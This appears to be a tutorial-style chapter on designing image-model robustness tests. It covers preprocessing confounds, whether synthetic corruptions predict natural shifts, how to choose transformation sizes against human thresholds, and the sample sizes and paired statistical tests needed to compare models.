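ImageNet and COCO store their photographs as JPEGs, so even the clean images have lost some detail. JPEG compresses an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. If we resize a photograph before compressing it again, the new blocks don't line up with the old ones, and the same quality setting can degrade the image by a different amount than it would without resizing. The order also matters when we add noise, because compressing the image afterward removes some of the noise.

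Preprocessing can change the apparent direction of an effect. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found this in a different task, telling generated images from real ones. The score was the probability that a method ranks a random generated image above a random real one. JPEG compression raised one method's score from 0.740 to 0.762 when images were resized to 512 pixels, but lowered it from 0.735 to 0.693 when they were kept at their original size. The paper attributes part of this odd result to differences in file format within the dataset. A dataset of dog and cat photographs would have the same weakness if every dog photograph were a heavily compressed JPEG and no cat photograph were.

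**Different input shapes.** A model with a square input can stretch a wide photograph to fit or add blank bars (letterboxing). *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) compared the two on ultrasound images from a handheld probe. With the same images and checkpoints, the average measurement error was 49.5 mm with stretching and 16.6 mm with letterboxing. Stretching squashed the heads along one axis, so the models underestimated the size of every one. The study was comparing two ultrasound devices, and stretching made the gap between them look about three times as large. Stretching one detector's test images and letterboxing another's could create a similar false gap.

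### Differences between software libraries

Two programs can decode the same JPEG file into slightly different pixels. The JPEG standard doesn't require decoders to agree bit for bit, as *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) explains, and some use a faster, less exact version of the decoding calculation. *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?* (2018) notes that whether TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, used the fast or the accurate version depended on the computer system.

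*SysNoise* (2023) measured the effect of such differences on more than 20 models. It trained the image models with one library, then tested them with four JPEG decoders, 11 resizing methods, a change of colour format and several differences in how the network runs. Together, these lowered performance by up to 9.97% in classification and 10.67% in detection. Resizing and decoding account for only part of those maximums, which also include the effect of rounding the network's numbers to lower precision. But *SysNoise* rates the effect of resizing as "very high" and that of decoding as "high".

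Losses from using resizing software the models weren't trained with don't cancel out when we compare models, because they differ between architecture families and tend to be smaller for larger models. A small CNN and a large transformer could appear to differ in robustness to blur just because the tester used such software for both. If the tester also ran the clean images through that software, the loss would show up as a lower clean score.

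Resizing an image in several steps can also produce a different result from resizing it once. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026) compared the two methods in several libraries. In its tests of smoothed linear and cubic resizing with the scikit-image library, the top label differed on at least 15% of crops. The comparison used no correct labels, so it doesn't show that accuracy fell, and the paper doesn't claim that classifiers are unusually sensitive to this kind of change. But a tester who gives one model a saved, resized copy and another model the original adds a second transformation to the experiment.

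Image-processing libraries can apply different changes under the same transformation name. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026), a speed test of such libraries, lists what each one did in the "affine" test, a combination of simple geometric changes. One library rotated the image by a random angle of up to 25 degrees and used a fixed shift and shear. TorchVision randomized the shift and shear as well. NVIDIA's DALI only rescaled and shifted the image. Testers should therefore create the transformed images with one program and give all models the same files.

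They can then estimate how much the software matters by changing one step at a time. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) has a suitable design. It recompresses images at three quality levels with two colour settings, and separately resizes them with four interpolation methods. If changing the interpolation method moves two models' scores by as much as the scores differ, the difference isn't good evidence about either model.

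### Do synthetic tests predict natural variation?

Taori and colleagues tested whether models that are robust to artificial changes are also robust to natural ones. Their natural test sets included new photographs, neighbouring video frames and the ObjectNet scenes. For networks with robustness training or extra data, they compared effective robustness, which removes the influence of clean accuracy, on corrupted photographs and on ImageNet-V2. The correlation was only 0.24, so effective robustness on one explains about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on the other. When they used adversarial attacks instead of corruptions, the correlation was −0.05.

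This is good evidence against using an average over corruptions as a general robustness score, but weaker evidence about any particular transformation. ImageNet-V2 contains ordinary photographs, so there is little reason to expect a network trained to resist noise to have an advantage on it. The networks also differed little in effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, where the best value among the more accurate ones was about two points, and such a narrow range makes any correlation harder to see.

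Some corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted performance on new photographs better than others. But networks trained with brightness changes or blur didn't gain much effective robustness on those photographs, so the correlation probably has another cause. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) selects corruptions by how well they predict results under natural variation, and reports selections that predict these results better than existing benchmarks do.

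The differences between video frames are closer to the small shifts a moving camera causes. Taori and colleagues scored each network on its worst answer among about 20 neighbouring frames. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on the other, so some resistance to artificial changes carried over. But among ResNet-50s, the adversarially trained networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary ones on the worst frames of the first set, because they had lost so much accuracy in general.

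Dan Hendrycks and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in 2021. They introduced ImageNet-R, a set of cartoons, embroidery and other renditions, and found that DeepAugment improved accuracy on it. Taori and colleagues confirmed this, measuring an effective robustness of 11.2 points for DeepAugment combined with AugMix. This result is compatible with the less encouraging one if training on artificial changes helps mainly with natural changes of a similar kind. DeepAugment alters textures and colours, which also differ between a photograph of a dog and an embroidery of one. Networks trained on extra data reached up to 29.1 points, though not all of them benefited.

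### Segmentation in real snow, fog and darkness

Newer evidence comes from semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image. The segmentation part of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports a strong correlation between scores on synthetic corruptions and on real bad weather, and concludes that synthetic images can stand in for real ones. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) give more detail on this analysis in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested models trained on the Cityscapes street scenes on two kinds of images: artificially corrupted Cityscapes images and ACDC, a set of real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

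| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

These are correlations between raw scores, and clean performance could produce them by itself. Let C be a model's clean score, S its score on synthetic corruptions and R its score on real ones. A better model usually has higher values of all three. If S and R have nothing else in common, and the relations are linear, then

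r(S, R) = r(S, C) × r(R, C)

where r is the correlation between two scores. If S and R each had a correlation of 0.87 with clean performance, the correlation between them would be 0.76, almost exactly the value in the first row. A model's special resistance to synthetic corruptions would then predict nothing about real weather.

The partial correlation removes this shared influence:

r(S, R given C) = [r(S, R) − r(S, C) r(R, C)] / √{[1 − r(S, C)²][1 − r(R, C)²]}

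If synthetic and natural scores each have a correlation of 0.87 with clean performance, the correlation between them after adjusting for clean performance is about 0.01. If their correlations with clean performance were only 0.6, it would be 0.62, and synthetic tests would be informative. Agnihotri and colleagues don't adjust for clean scores, so we can't tell from their result which case is closer to the truth. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports that clean and corrupted scores rise together among segmentation models, so the adjustment is important.

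The results for individual conditions also call for caution. Synthetic frost, which overlays a picture of ice crystals, predicts performance in real fog better than synthetic fog does. We would expect the opposite if synthetic tests worked by imitating real conditions, so the frost result more likely reflects general differences in quality between the models. The snow result is more promising, although several of the models are different sizes of the same design and so aren't independent. Brightness, at 0.270, is a poor substitute for night photographs, which also have noise, glare and motion blur.

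Koddenbrock and colleagues try to make synthetic tests more relevant by giving a language model a description of the intended use and having it choose corruptions from a list. For satellite images, for example, it chose artificial clouds. Among three vision-language models, CLIP was the most robust overall, but SigLIP did relatively better in some of the six areas of use. Choosing corruptions this way makes a test less likely to include irrelevant ones, but photographs of real clouds are still needed to check whether artificial clouds affect a model in the same way.

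### Natural changes and object detectors

COCO-O provides the closest comparison for detectors, because Mao and colleagues tested some of the same design changes as Michaelis and colleagues. The table shows how many points of mAP each change added to a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. The second column gives results on Michaelis and colleagues' synthetic corruptions, and the other results come from Mao and colleagues.

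| Change | Synthetic corruptions | Clean COCO | COCO-O | COCO-O, weather only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 backbone | +2.7 | +2.0 | +2.7 | +5.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 backbone | +5.2 | +3.8 | +3.6 | +6.5 |
| Cascade head | +1.9 | +2.9 | +1.8 | +2.7 |

The Cascade head helped more than the ResNet-101 backbone on clean photographs but less on both synthetic corruptions and natural changes. In real rain, snow and fog, the backbone helped almost twice as much as the head. The backbone therefore matters more under natural changes too. Because most of the detector stays the same in each row, this is better evidence than a correlation across unrelated models, though it covers only three changes.

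Transformer heads did badly on COCO-O. DETR scored 42.0 mAP on clean images, more than Faster R-CNN with any of the backbones in the table, but only 17.1 on COCO-O. Mao and colleagues suspect that its learned queries depend too heavily on the training images, but they don't establish the cause. Faster R-CNN scored 20.0 on COCO-O with a ResNeXt-101 backbone, 21.1 with Swin-T and 24.9 with PVTv2-B2. The last two are transformers that reduce their resolution in stages. The controlled tests didn't include ConvNeXt, so they can't show whether transformers have an advantage over modern CNNs.

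Mao and colleagues also report effective robustness, but their version is closely tied to retention. They fitted a line to 11 older detectors and obtained

effective robustness = COCO-O mAP − 0.45 × clean mAP = clean mAP × (retention − 0.45)

Two detectors that both keep half of their clean mAP therefore get different effective robustness scores if one is better on clean images. A detector with a clean mAP of 40 scores 2 points, and one with a clean mAP of 60 scores 3. The highest-ranked detectors have very high clean mAP, so some of their effective robustness comes from this formula.

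Training on stylised copies of the COCO images raised mAP on COCO-O from 16.4 to 20.4, a larger gain than the 2.2 points that Michaelis and colleagues found under synthetic corruptions. This result does not show that the method helps with natural variation in general, because stylised images borrow their textures from paintings, and COCO-O includes paintings, cartoons and sketches. Separate results for COCO-O's 961 weather images would be more informative for someone who wants to use the detector outdoors.

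The detector with the best COCO-O score in 2023 used EVA, a backbone with about a billion parameters and large-scale pre-training. Among detectors trained only on the standard data, ViTDet-H had the highest effective robustness, at 7.9 points, but it didn't reach the overall top ten. Mao and colleagues warn that the large models may have been trained on images like those in COCO-O, which come from ordinary web searches. New photographs of real fog and snow would reduce that risk. Testers could then score the same detectors on these photographs, on synthetic fog and snow, and on clean images, and calculate the partial correlation missing from the segmentation results.

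## How large should the transformations be?

A useful test needs transformations large enough that some models fail and small enough that some still succeed. If we rotate photographs by half a degree, nearly every classifier stays as accurate as it was on the originals, so the test can't separate a robust model from a fragile one. The same problem occurs when we add so much noise that every classifier is guessing, which is called a floor effect. A very large transformation can also hide the object, so that the original label no longer describes the picture.

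Bai and colleagues encountered the floor effect when they compared DeiT-S with ResNet-50 under an adversarial attack that neither network had been trained to resist. The attack can change each pixel by up to a fixed limit, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Largest change per pixel | DeiT-S accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.001 | 22.1 | 17.8 |
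| 4/255 (about 0.016) | 0 | 0 |

At 4/255, a standard limit in attack research, the two networks look equally fragile. At 0.001, the transformer leads by 4.3 points, but both networks have already lost more than 50 points, so testing a few smaller sizes would show more about how they differ. However, ordinary image files store only 256 brightness levels, and 0.001 is about a quarter of one step, so saving the attacked image would round the change away. The lead at 0.001 therefore has little practical meaning. DetecBench's worst-case scores have a similar floor effect.

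The same size of transformation can be moderate for some models and far too large for another. Koddenbrock and colleagues tested three vision-language models on photographs of facial expressions. ALIGN was the most accurate on the unaltered photographs, but its accuracy fell almost to chance with the smallest amount of noise, while CLIP and SigLIP were robust to the same noise.

### What the numbered levels mean

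Hendrycks and Dietterich gave each ImageNet-C corruption five levels because a corruption can be harmless or destructive depending on its strength. Each level is a preset value of that corruption's own parameter, such as the amount of noise or the width of a blur, so level 3 blur and level 3 noise may not be equally difficult. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjusted for differences in difficulty only afterwards, by dividing a classifier's errors by AlexNet's errors on the same corruption.

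Even similar corruptions can affect accuracy differently at the same severity level. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representation of an image, reports that Gaussian noise noticeably lowers CLIP's accuracy from level 3, but shot noise does so only from level 4. The benchmark omits level 5 because the damage often hides the object.

We can still compare two models on level 3 of blur, since both receive the same pictures. But if a model loses 10 points at level 3 of blur and 25 at level 3 of noise, we can't conclude that it is more sensitive to noise, because other parameter values could reverse the result. Averages over corruption types also depend on these values. If the noise settings happen to be harsher than the blur settings, noise has more influence on which model scores higher.

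Another approach is to choose the levels based on a network's error. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) introduced new test sets built from 30 further corruptions, with levels chosen so that a baseline network's average error was within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C. This makes the new sets about as hard as ImageNet-C for that network, but not necessarily for others. If we chose levels at which ResNet-50 loses 20 points on each corruption, it would look equally sensitive to all of them by construction.

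### Expected conditions and physical units

For a known use, the best range is the one that the camera will meet. If a dashboard camera never tilts by more than five degrees, accuracy at 45 degrees is irrelevant to its buyer. Koddenbrock and colleagues define performance in use as an average over settings drawn from a distribution for that use:

accuracy in use = Σₛ p(s) a(s)

Here p(s) is how often setting s occurs and a(s) is the accuracy at that setting. A log of the dashboard camera's real tilt angles would be good evidence for p(s).

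Physical settings are easy to reproduce, but the unit affects what we hold equal. Consider a shift of 16 pixels at the model's input:

| Input width (pixels) | Patch width (pixels) | Shift as share of width | Shift in patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 16 | 7.1% | 1 |
| 384 | 16 | 4.2% | 1 |
| 224 | 14 | 7.1% | 1.14 |
| 224 | 32 | 7.1% | 0.5 |

For the models with 16-pixel patches, this 16-pixel shift moves whole patches without changing their contents, except at the border. These models may therefore handle it better than a 15-pixel shift, and a test that uses only multiples of 16 would miss the difference. Shifting the 384-pixel image by 7.1% of its width takes about 27 pixels, or 1.7 patches, so no single shift can be both the same share of the width and the same number of patches for the two input sizes. A test of camera movement should shift both inputs by the same share of the photograph,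 while a test of the patch grid should set the shift in pixels at the model's input.

The angle of a rotation doesn't depend on the image's resolution, but the same rotation moves pixels further the farther they are from the centre. A rotation by θ moves a pixel at distance r from the centre by 2r sin(θ/2). In a 224-pixel image, a five-degree rotation leaves the centre in place and moves the middle of each edge by 9.8 pixels. The standard deviation of noise needs a stated pixel scale, because 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 is equivalent to 25.5 on a scale from 0 to 255.

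The same setting can also affect two photographs differently. Brightening a dark photograph may make the object clearer, while brightening a pale one washes the object out. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (2025) therefore treats the clean photograph, along with the corruption's type and severity, as a cause of the final image.

### Equal image distance

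Testers can instead choose settings that change each photograph by the same measured amount. The simplest common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values from 0 to 1,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the two images. A lower PSNR means a larger change.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images, x and y. Without two small constants that prevent division by zero, it is

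SSIM = [2μₓμᵧ / (μₓ² + μᵧ²)] × [2σₓᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where μ is a window's mean, σ² its variance and σₓᵧ the covariance between the two windows. Identical windows score 1.

Take a window with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. We can brighten every pixel by 0.1, or add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1:

| Change | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Brighter by 0.1 | 20 dB | 0.98 |
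| Noise of 0.1 | 20 dB | 0.67 |

The changes have the same PSNR, although brightening keeps every edge and texture intact. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) also rejects mean squared error as a measure of perceived change. SSIM does better here, but both PSNR and SSIM fail for shifts. Moving a checkerboard of one-pixel black and white squares by one pixel switches the colour of every pixel. PSNR falls to 0 dB and SSIM to −1, its minimum, yet the pattern looks the same. Image distance is therefore more suitable for noise, blur and compression than for geometric transformations.

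### Human recognition thresholds

Hu and colleagues set the upper limit by testing people. They reasoned that if a change doesn't affect a person's answer, it shouldn't affect a vision system's answer either. They measured the size of each change with visual information fidelity (VIF), an estimate of how much of the original's information a viewer can still extract:

visual change v = 1 − VIF

A value of 0 means no information is lost, and 1 means all of it is. The value v is also 0 for changes that are invisible or that improve the image.

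Hu and colleagues asked about 2,000 people whether photographs shown for 0.2 seconds each contained a car. For each of eight transformations, they used 1,000 pairs of original and changed photographs and showed each image to five people, which gave 40,000 answers about changed images and as many about originals. They sorted the answers by the amount of visual change and used a statistical test to find the amount at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. They set a separate threshold for consistency.

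| Transformation | Accuracy threshold | Consistency threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| RGB colour change | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

These values come from the paper's table, and its text gives slightly lower ones for brightness. The accuracy thresholds range from 0.48 to 0.98, so transformations with the same visual change v can differ in difficulty, even for people.

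The thresholds also depend on the images and the task. For JPEG compression, the accuracy threshold was 0.94 on ImageNet but 0.60 on CIFAR-10's tiny photographs. People can probably spot a car in an image too degraded to show a dog's breed, so the car thresholds may be too high for a test with 1,000 categories. A statistical test can also miss a real drop when it has few answers, which would set the threshold too high.

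Compared with these human ranges, ImageNet-C covers too narrow a range for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost, and too wide a range for brightness. The range can change which model is most accurate. CIFAR-10-C also covers too narrow a range for JPEG compression. On its JPEG-compressed images, a network called RLAT had the highest accuracy of the seven networks tested (99.1%), but over the full human range its accuracy was 94.4%, which tied for fifth.

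Large transformations don't guarantee that models will differ. All six ImageNet networks correctly classified at least 99% of the noisy images as "car" or "not car" because the task was so easy. Noise lowered their accuracy by 0.11 to 0.45 points, while Hu and colleagues' test allowed a margin of error of about one point for ResNet-50. A harder task would avoid this ceiling effect.

### Measuring over the full range of visual change

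Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the method to 14 corruptions, 16 object categories and 7,718 participants. Instead of stopping at a threshold, they averaged accuracy over all degrees of visual change:

R = ∫₀¹ a(v) dv

To estimate R, they applied transformations with randomly chosen settings, measured v for each image and sorted the images into 40 bins by v. They calculated the accuracy in each bin, fitted a smooth curve that can never rise, and took the area under it. A degree of change therefore doesn't get more weight just because more images fall in its bin.

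ImageNet-C covers much less of this range. Shen and colleagues counted only bins with at least 20 images and found that it covers 59% of the range for brightness, 44% for Gaussian noise and 33% for motion blur. It has almost no images with Gaussian noise below v = 0.5, so its noise score mostly reflects heavy noise. A ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images was more accurate on ImageNet-C's noisy images than one trained on both stylised images and ordinary photographs, but it had a smaller area under the full curve.

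The area can also hide differences between models. Under uniform noise, DeiT-B was more accurate than the smaller DeiT-S until v reached about 0.8, after which its accuracy fell rapidly below that of DeiT-S.

Averaging up to v = 1 also gives weight to images that people can no longer recognise. Under Gaussian noise, the best three networks were more accurate than people above v = 0.85, so these images still contained some information about the label. People might also have done better with more than 0.2 seconds to view each image. Testers can report the area up to the human threshold separately from the area beyond it.

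Measuring human thresholds takes a lot of work, but one threshold may serve for several corruptions. Shen and colleagues found no significant difference among people's accuracy curves for four kinds of noise, or among their curves for five kinds of blur. Networks were less consistent, and most came closer to human performance under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise. Neither study covers shifts or rotations, because VIF doesn't apply to them. Testers could repeat the recognition experiment for these transformations and record the threshold directly in pixels or degrees.

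### Test a range of sizes and show the curve

The safest design is a sweep, which tests each model at several transformation sizes, from no change up to the largest change at which people can still recognise the objects. Testers should fix the sizes before they compare the models, so that they can't choose sizes that favour the model they prefer. A pilot test on other photographs can show whether the range produces both small and large drops in performance.

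Evenly spaced parameter values are often a poor choice. Shen and colleagues found that shot noise grows exponentially with its parameter, so evenly spaced values produced few images with slight noise. Sizes that double at each step cover small transformations in more detail.

Suppose that two invented models, G and H, classify photographs with increasing blur:

| Blur width (pixels) | G accuracy (%) | H accuracy (%) |
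|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 78 | 70 |
| 2 | 72 | 62 |
| 4 | 52 | 54 |
| 8 | 28 | 44 |
| **Average of the four blurred sizes** | 57.5 | 57.5 |

The models look equally robust on average, but G is up to ten points better under slight blur and H is 16 points better under heavy blur. If we join the points with straight lines, the curves cross at a blur width of about 3.7 pixels. If 40% of a camera's photographs had a blur width of 1 pixel, 30% had 2 pixels, 20% had 4 and 10% had 8, G would be right on 66.0% of them and H on 61.8%.

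Another possible summary is the area under the curve divided by the width of the range. This value depends on the scale and range of the horizontal axis, so anyone who reports it should state both. On a linear axis from 0 to 8 pixels of blur width, H has a higher value than G (56.6 against 54.8), but G has the higher value (59.0 against 57.7) on an axis from 1 to 8 pixels with equal spacing for each doubling, which gives slight blur more weight.

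A threshold summary gives the transformation size at which accuracy falls to a chosen level, and the choice of level can change which model looks more robust. G falls to 60% at 3.2 pixels and H at 2.5, but G falls to 40% at 6 pixels while H is still above 40% at 8. The summary is useful when an application has a minimum acceptable accuracy, but it can't replace the full accuracy curve.

### CNS-Bench

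Rankings of real models change with size as well. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, tested more than 40 classifiers on generated images with gradual changes in weather or style. They used a diffusion model, which generates pictures from text, and trained small adapters for 14 changes, including snow, fog, cartoon style and painting style. A scale s controls how strongly an adapter alters the model:

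new weights = original weights + s × adapter weights

The benchmark has 100 ImageNet classes and six scales from 0 to 2.5. The adapters act only in the last 75% of the generation steps, which helps preserve the object's shape.

At a large scale, the generated object may no longer belong to its class. Dünkel and colleagues filtered out such images by using CLIP and DINOv2 to compare each image with its text description and its unaltered version. The filter removed 88% of the images that no longer showed the class and 12% of the valid ones. A simpler filter that used only CLIP removed 36% of the valid images, including many difficult ones, which made ResNet-50's accuracy drop look too small. The improved filter may still favour CLIP and DINOv2, which are also among the tested models.

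The next table shows accuracy averaged over the 14 changes. DeiT3-B is a vision transformer with a newer training recipe than DeiT-B.

| Model | Scale 0 | Scale 1 | Scale 1.5 | Scale 2 | Scale 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| DeiT3-B | 91% | 90% | 88% | 84% | 79% |
| DINOv2-L | 92% | 92% | 91% | 89% | 86% |

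At scale 1, no model in the table loses more than two points, so a benchmark that stopped there would barely separate them. At scale 2.5, the losses range from 6 to 19 points, and ConvNeXt-B no longer leads DeiT3-B, which it beat by two points on unaltered images.

Model rankings can change more sharply under individual changes. In painting style, ViT did better than the other architectures at a small scale but worse at large scales. The order stayed the same at every scale in cartoon style. Dünkel and colleagues also found that rankings changed across seven levels of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption, so the effect isn't limited to generated images.

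They also recorded each image's failure point, the smallest scale at which a model misclassifies it. Failures accumulated gradually under snow, but many cartoon images failed abruptly at scale 1.5. One possible reason is that ImageNet has a "comic book" class. A dog drawn as a cartoon could reasonably receive that label, so the transformation may have made the original label ambiguous.

The scales have no physical unit, so scale 2 of snow doesn't correspond to a known snowfall. In a separate test with ten object categories, a ResNet-50 kept about 95% accuracy under generated weather up to scale 1.5 and began to lose accuracy at scale 2. Even then, it did better than it did on real photographs of bad weather. Dünkel and colleagues attribute this gap to other differences in the real photographs, such as image quality and size.

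Dünkel and colleagues conclude that state-space models are more robust than transformers and CNNs. VMamba's relative corruption error, averaged over all changes, was 0.574, compared with 0.610 for DeiT3-B, 0.686 for ConvNeXt-B and 0.926 for ViT-B (lower is better). But DeiT3-B and ViT-B have nearly the same architecture, and the gap between them is almost nine times VMamba's lead over DeiT3-B, so differences in training could easily account for that lead. The order also changes without the correction for clean error, which puts ConvNeXt-B first of the four at 0.359, ahead of VMamba at 0.371.

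## How many images and random draws are needed?

About 8,000 images can be enough to detect a one-point difference in accuracy between two checkpoints if both are tested on the same images. A claim about the architectures behind those checkpoints also requires several training runs of each, and adding images can't replace those runs.

### The standard error of an accuracy

If we replaced 1,000 test photographs with 1,000 others of the same kind, a model's accuracy would change slightly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a language-model test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set, and the same reasoning works for photographs. Give each image a score of 1 if the model classifies it correctly and 0 if not. If the model would be right on a share p of the larger set, a single score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The variances of n independent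 scores add up to np(1 − p), and dividing the total by n to get an average divides its variance by n². The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and p, is therefore

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

At 75% accuracy, the standard error is 1.37 points for 1,000 images and 0.19 points for 50,000. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or 2.7 points for 1,000 images and 0.4 for 50,000. Halving the interval takes four times as many images. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found that the standard error formula matched well with the spread they measured by resampling the data in three classification tasks.

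The 1.96 rule is unreliable for small samples with accuracies near 0 or 100%. For 98 correct answers out of 100, it gives an interval from 95.3% to 100.7%, which extends past 100%. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 93.0% to 99.4%. It contains every possible true accuracy p for which the observed 98% lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) compares the Wilson interval with several other methods.

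### Paired comparisons and McNemar's test

Two design choices determine how many images a comparison needs. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The power, often 80%, is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size δ. An observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. The true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out for this to happen 80% of the time. The required number of images is therefore

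n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where V/n is the variance of the measured difference. If each model sees its own sample of images and both are about 75% accurate, V is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.375. Detecting a one-point difference then takes about 29,400 images per model.

Testing both models on the same images usually takes far fewer. For each image, subtract model B's score from model A's. The result is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. If these first two cases make up shares b and c of the images, then

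V = b + c − (b − c)²

Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't count toward b or c. If exactly one model is right on 10% of the images, detecting a one-point difference in accuracy takes about 7,800 images. The table gives the number of images needed for three sizes of difference.

| Exactly one model right | 0.5 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of images | 15,700 | 3,900 | 970 |
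| 10% of images | 31,400 | 7,800 | 1,950 |
| 20% of images | 62,800 | 15,700 | 3,900 |
| Separate samples, per model | 117,700 | 29,400 | 7,400 |

If two models with 75% accuracy made unrelated mistakes, exactly one would be right on 37.5% of the images, and the only benefit of pairing would be not needing a second set of photographs. Real models tend to fail on the same difficult images. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) trained 50 ResNet-50s that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training images. On average, pairs of these networks gave different labels on 16% of ImageNet validation photographs. Exactly one network can be right only when the labels differ, so this happened on at most 16% of the photographs on average. On ObjectNet, a harder set, pairs gave different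 labels on 51% of photographs. Disagreement on clean images may therefore be lower than on transformed ones, so a tester should estimate it from a pilot test on transformed images.

McNemar's test uses only the images on which exactly one model is right. If the models are equally accurate, each of these images is like a fair coin toss. With n_E images that only model E gets right and n_F that only model F gets right, the test statistic is

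z = (n_E − n_F) / √(n_E + n_F)

and an absolute value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The invented models E and F, which were right on 600 and 580 of 1,000 blurred photographs, illustrate why their totals aren't enough. If E alone is right on 60 images and F alone on 40, z is 2.0. If the counts are 160 and 140, the totals are the same but z is only 1.2. The first result is borderline, since an exact coin-toss calculation gives a probability of 5.7% for a split at least this uneven. Testers should use the exact calculation when disagreements are few.

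The relevant confidence interval for comparing two methods is the one around their difference, because comparing two separate intervals by eye ignores the pairing. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Cataloging Astronomical Images* (2025) warns that, in its plots, the bands for two methods may overlap even when their difference is statistically significant.

### Comparing two drops

A comparison of drops in accuracy involves four answers per image, two from each model. For image i, compute

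Dᵢ = (A clean − A transformed) − (B clean − B transformed)

with each answer scored 0 or 1. The average of D is the difference between the two drops, and its standard error is the standard deviation of D divided by √n. Suppose that models A and B, whose accuracy fell by 20 and 15 points under blur, gave these results on 1,000 photographs:

| D | Images |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 150 |
| 0 | 740 |
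| −1 | 100 |
| −2 | 5 |

A value of 2 means that blur turned A's answer from right to wrong and B's from wrong to right. The average is 0.05, or five points, and the standard error is 1.7 points. The 95% interval for the difference in drops runs from 1.7 to 8.3 points, so A's larger drop is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

Detecting a difference in drops usually takes more images than detecting a difference in accuracy, because each of the four answers can vary. With the same spread of D, detecting a one-point difference in drops would take about 22,800 images, nearly three times the 7,800 for accuracy. Retention is a ratio of two averages, so it has no value for a single image and needs the resampling method described below for mAP.

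### More images or more draws per image?

A tester can rotate each photograph by ten random angles, or generate ten noise patterns for it, and collect ten answers per image. These answers aren't independent. A clear photograph of a dog probably stays easy at most angles, and a dark photograph of a rare bird stays hard. If the scores for two draws of the same image have correlation ρ, the variance of the average over n images and k draws per image is

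[p(1 − p) / n] × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

so the k draws are worth k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent images. With ρ = 0.6, ten draws are worth 10/6.4, or about 1.6 images, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.6, or 1.7. The table shows four ways to spend 10,000 model runs at 75% accuracy and this correlation.

| Images | Draws per image | Equivalent independent images | Standard error (points) |
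|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.43 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 6,250 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,560 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 166 | 3.37 |

The correlation varies widely between tasks. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of language models that edit code, ran each of 36 tasks 13 times. The factor 1 + 12ρ for its paired differences ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, so 13 runs of one task gave as much information as single runs of between just over 1 and 5.4 tasks. The study concludes that more tasks would have increased its statistical power but more repetitions would not. For images, a pilot with two draws per photograph is enough to estimate ρ as the correlation between the two columns of scores. For a comparison of two models, the relevant correlation is between the two columns of score differences, and it may be lower.

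Extra draws are still worthwhile when labelled images are expensive. If a new labelled image costs as much as C extra model runs, the most economical number of draws is

k = √[C(1 − ρ) / ρ]

With ρ = 0.6 and C = 20, this gives about four draws per image. If a new image takes no more resources than an extra draw, one draw per image is best.

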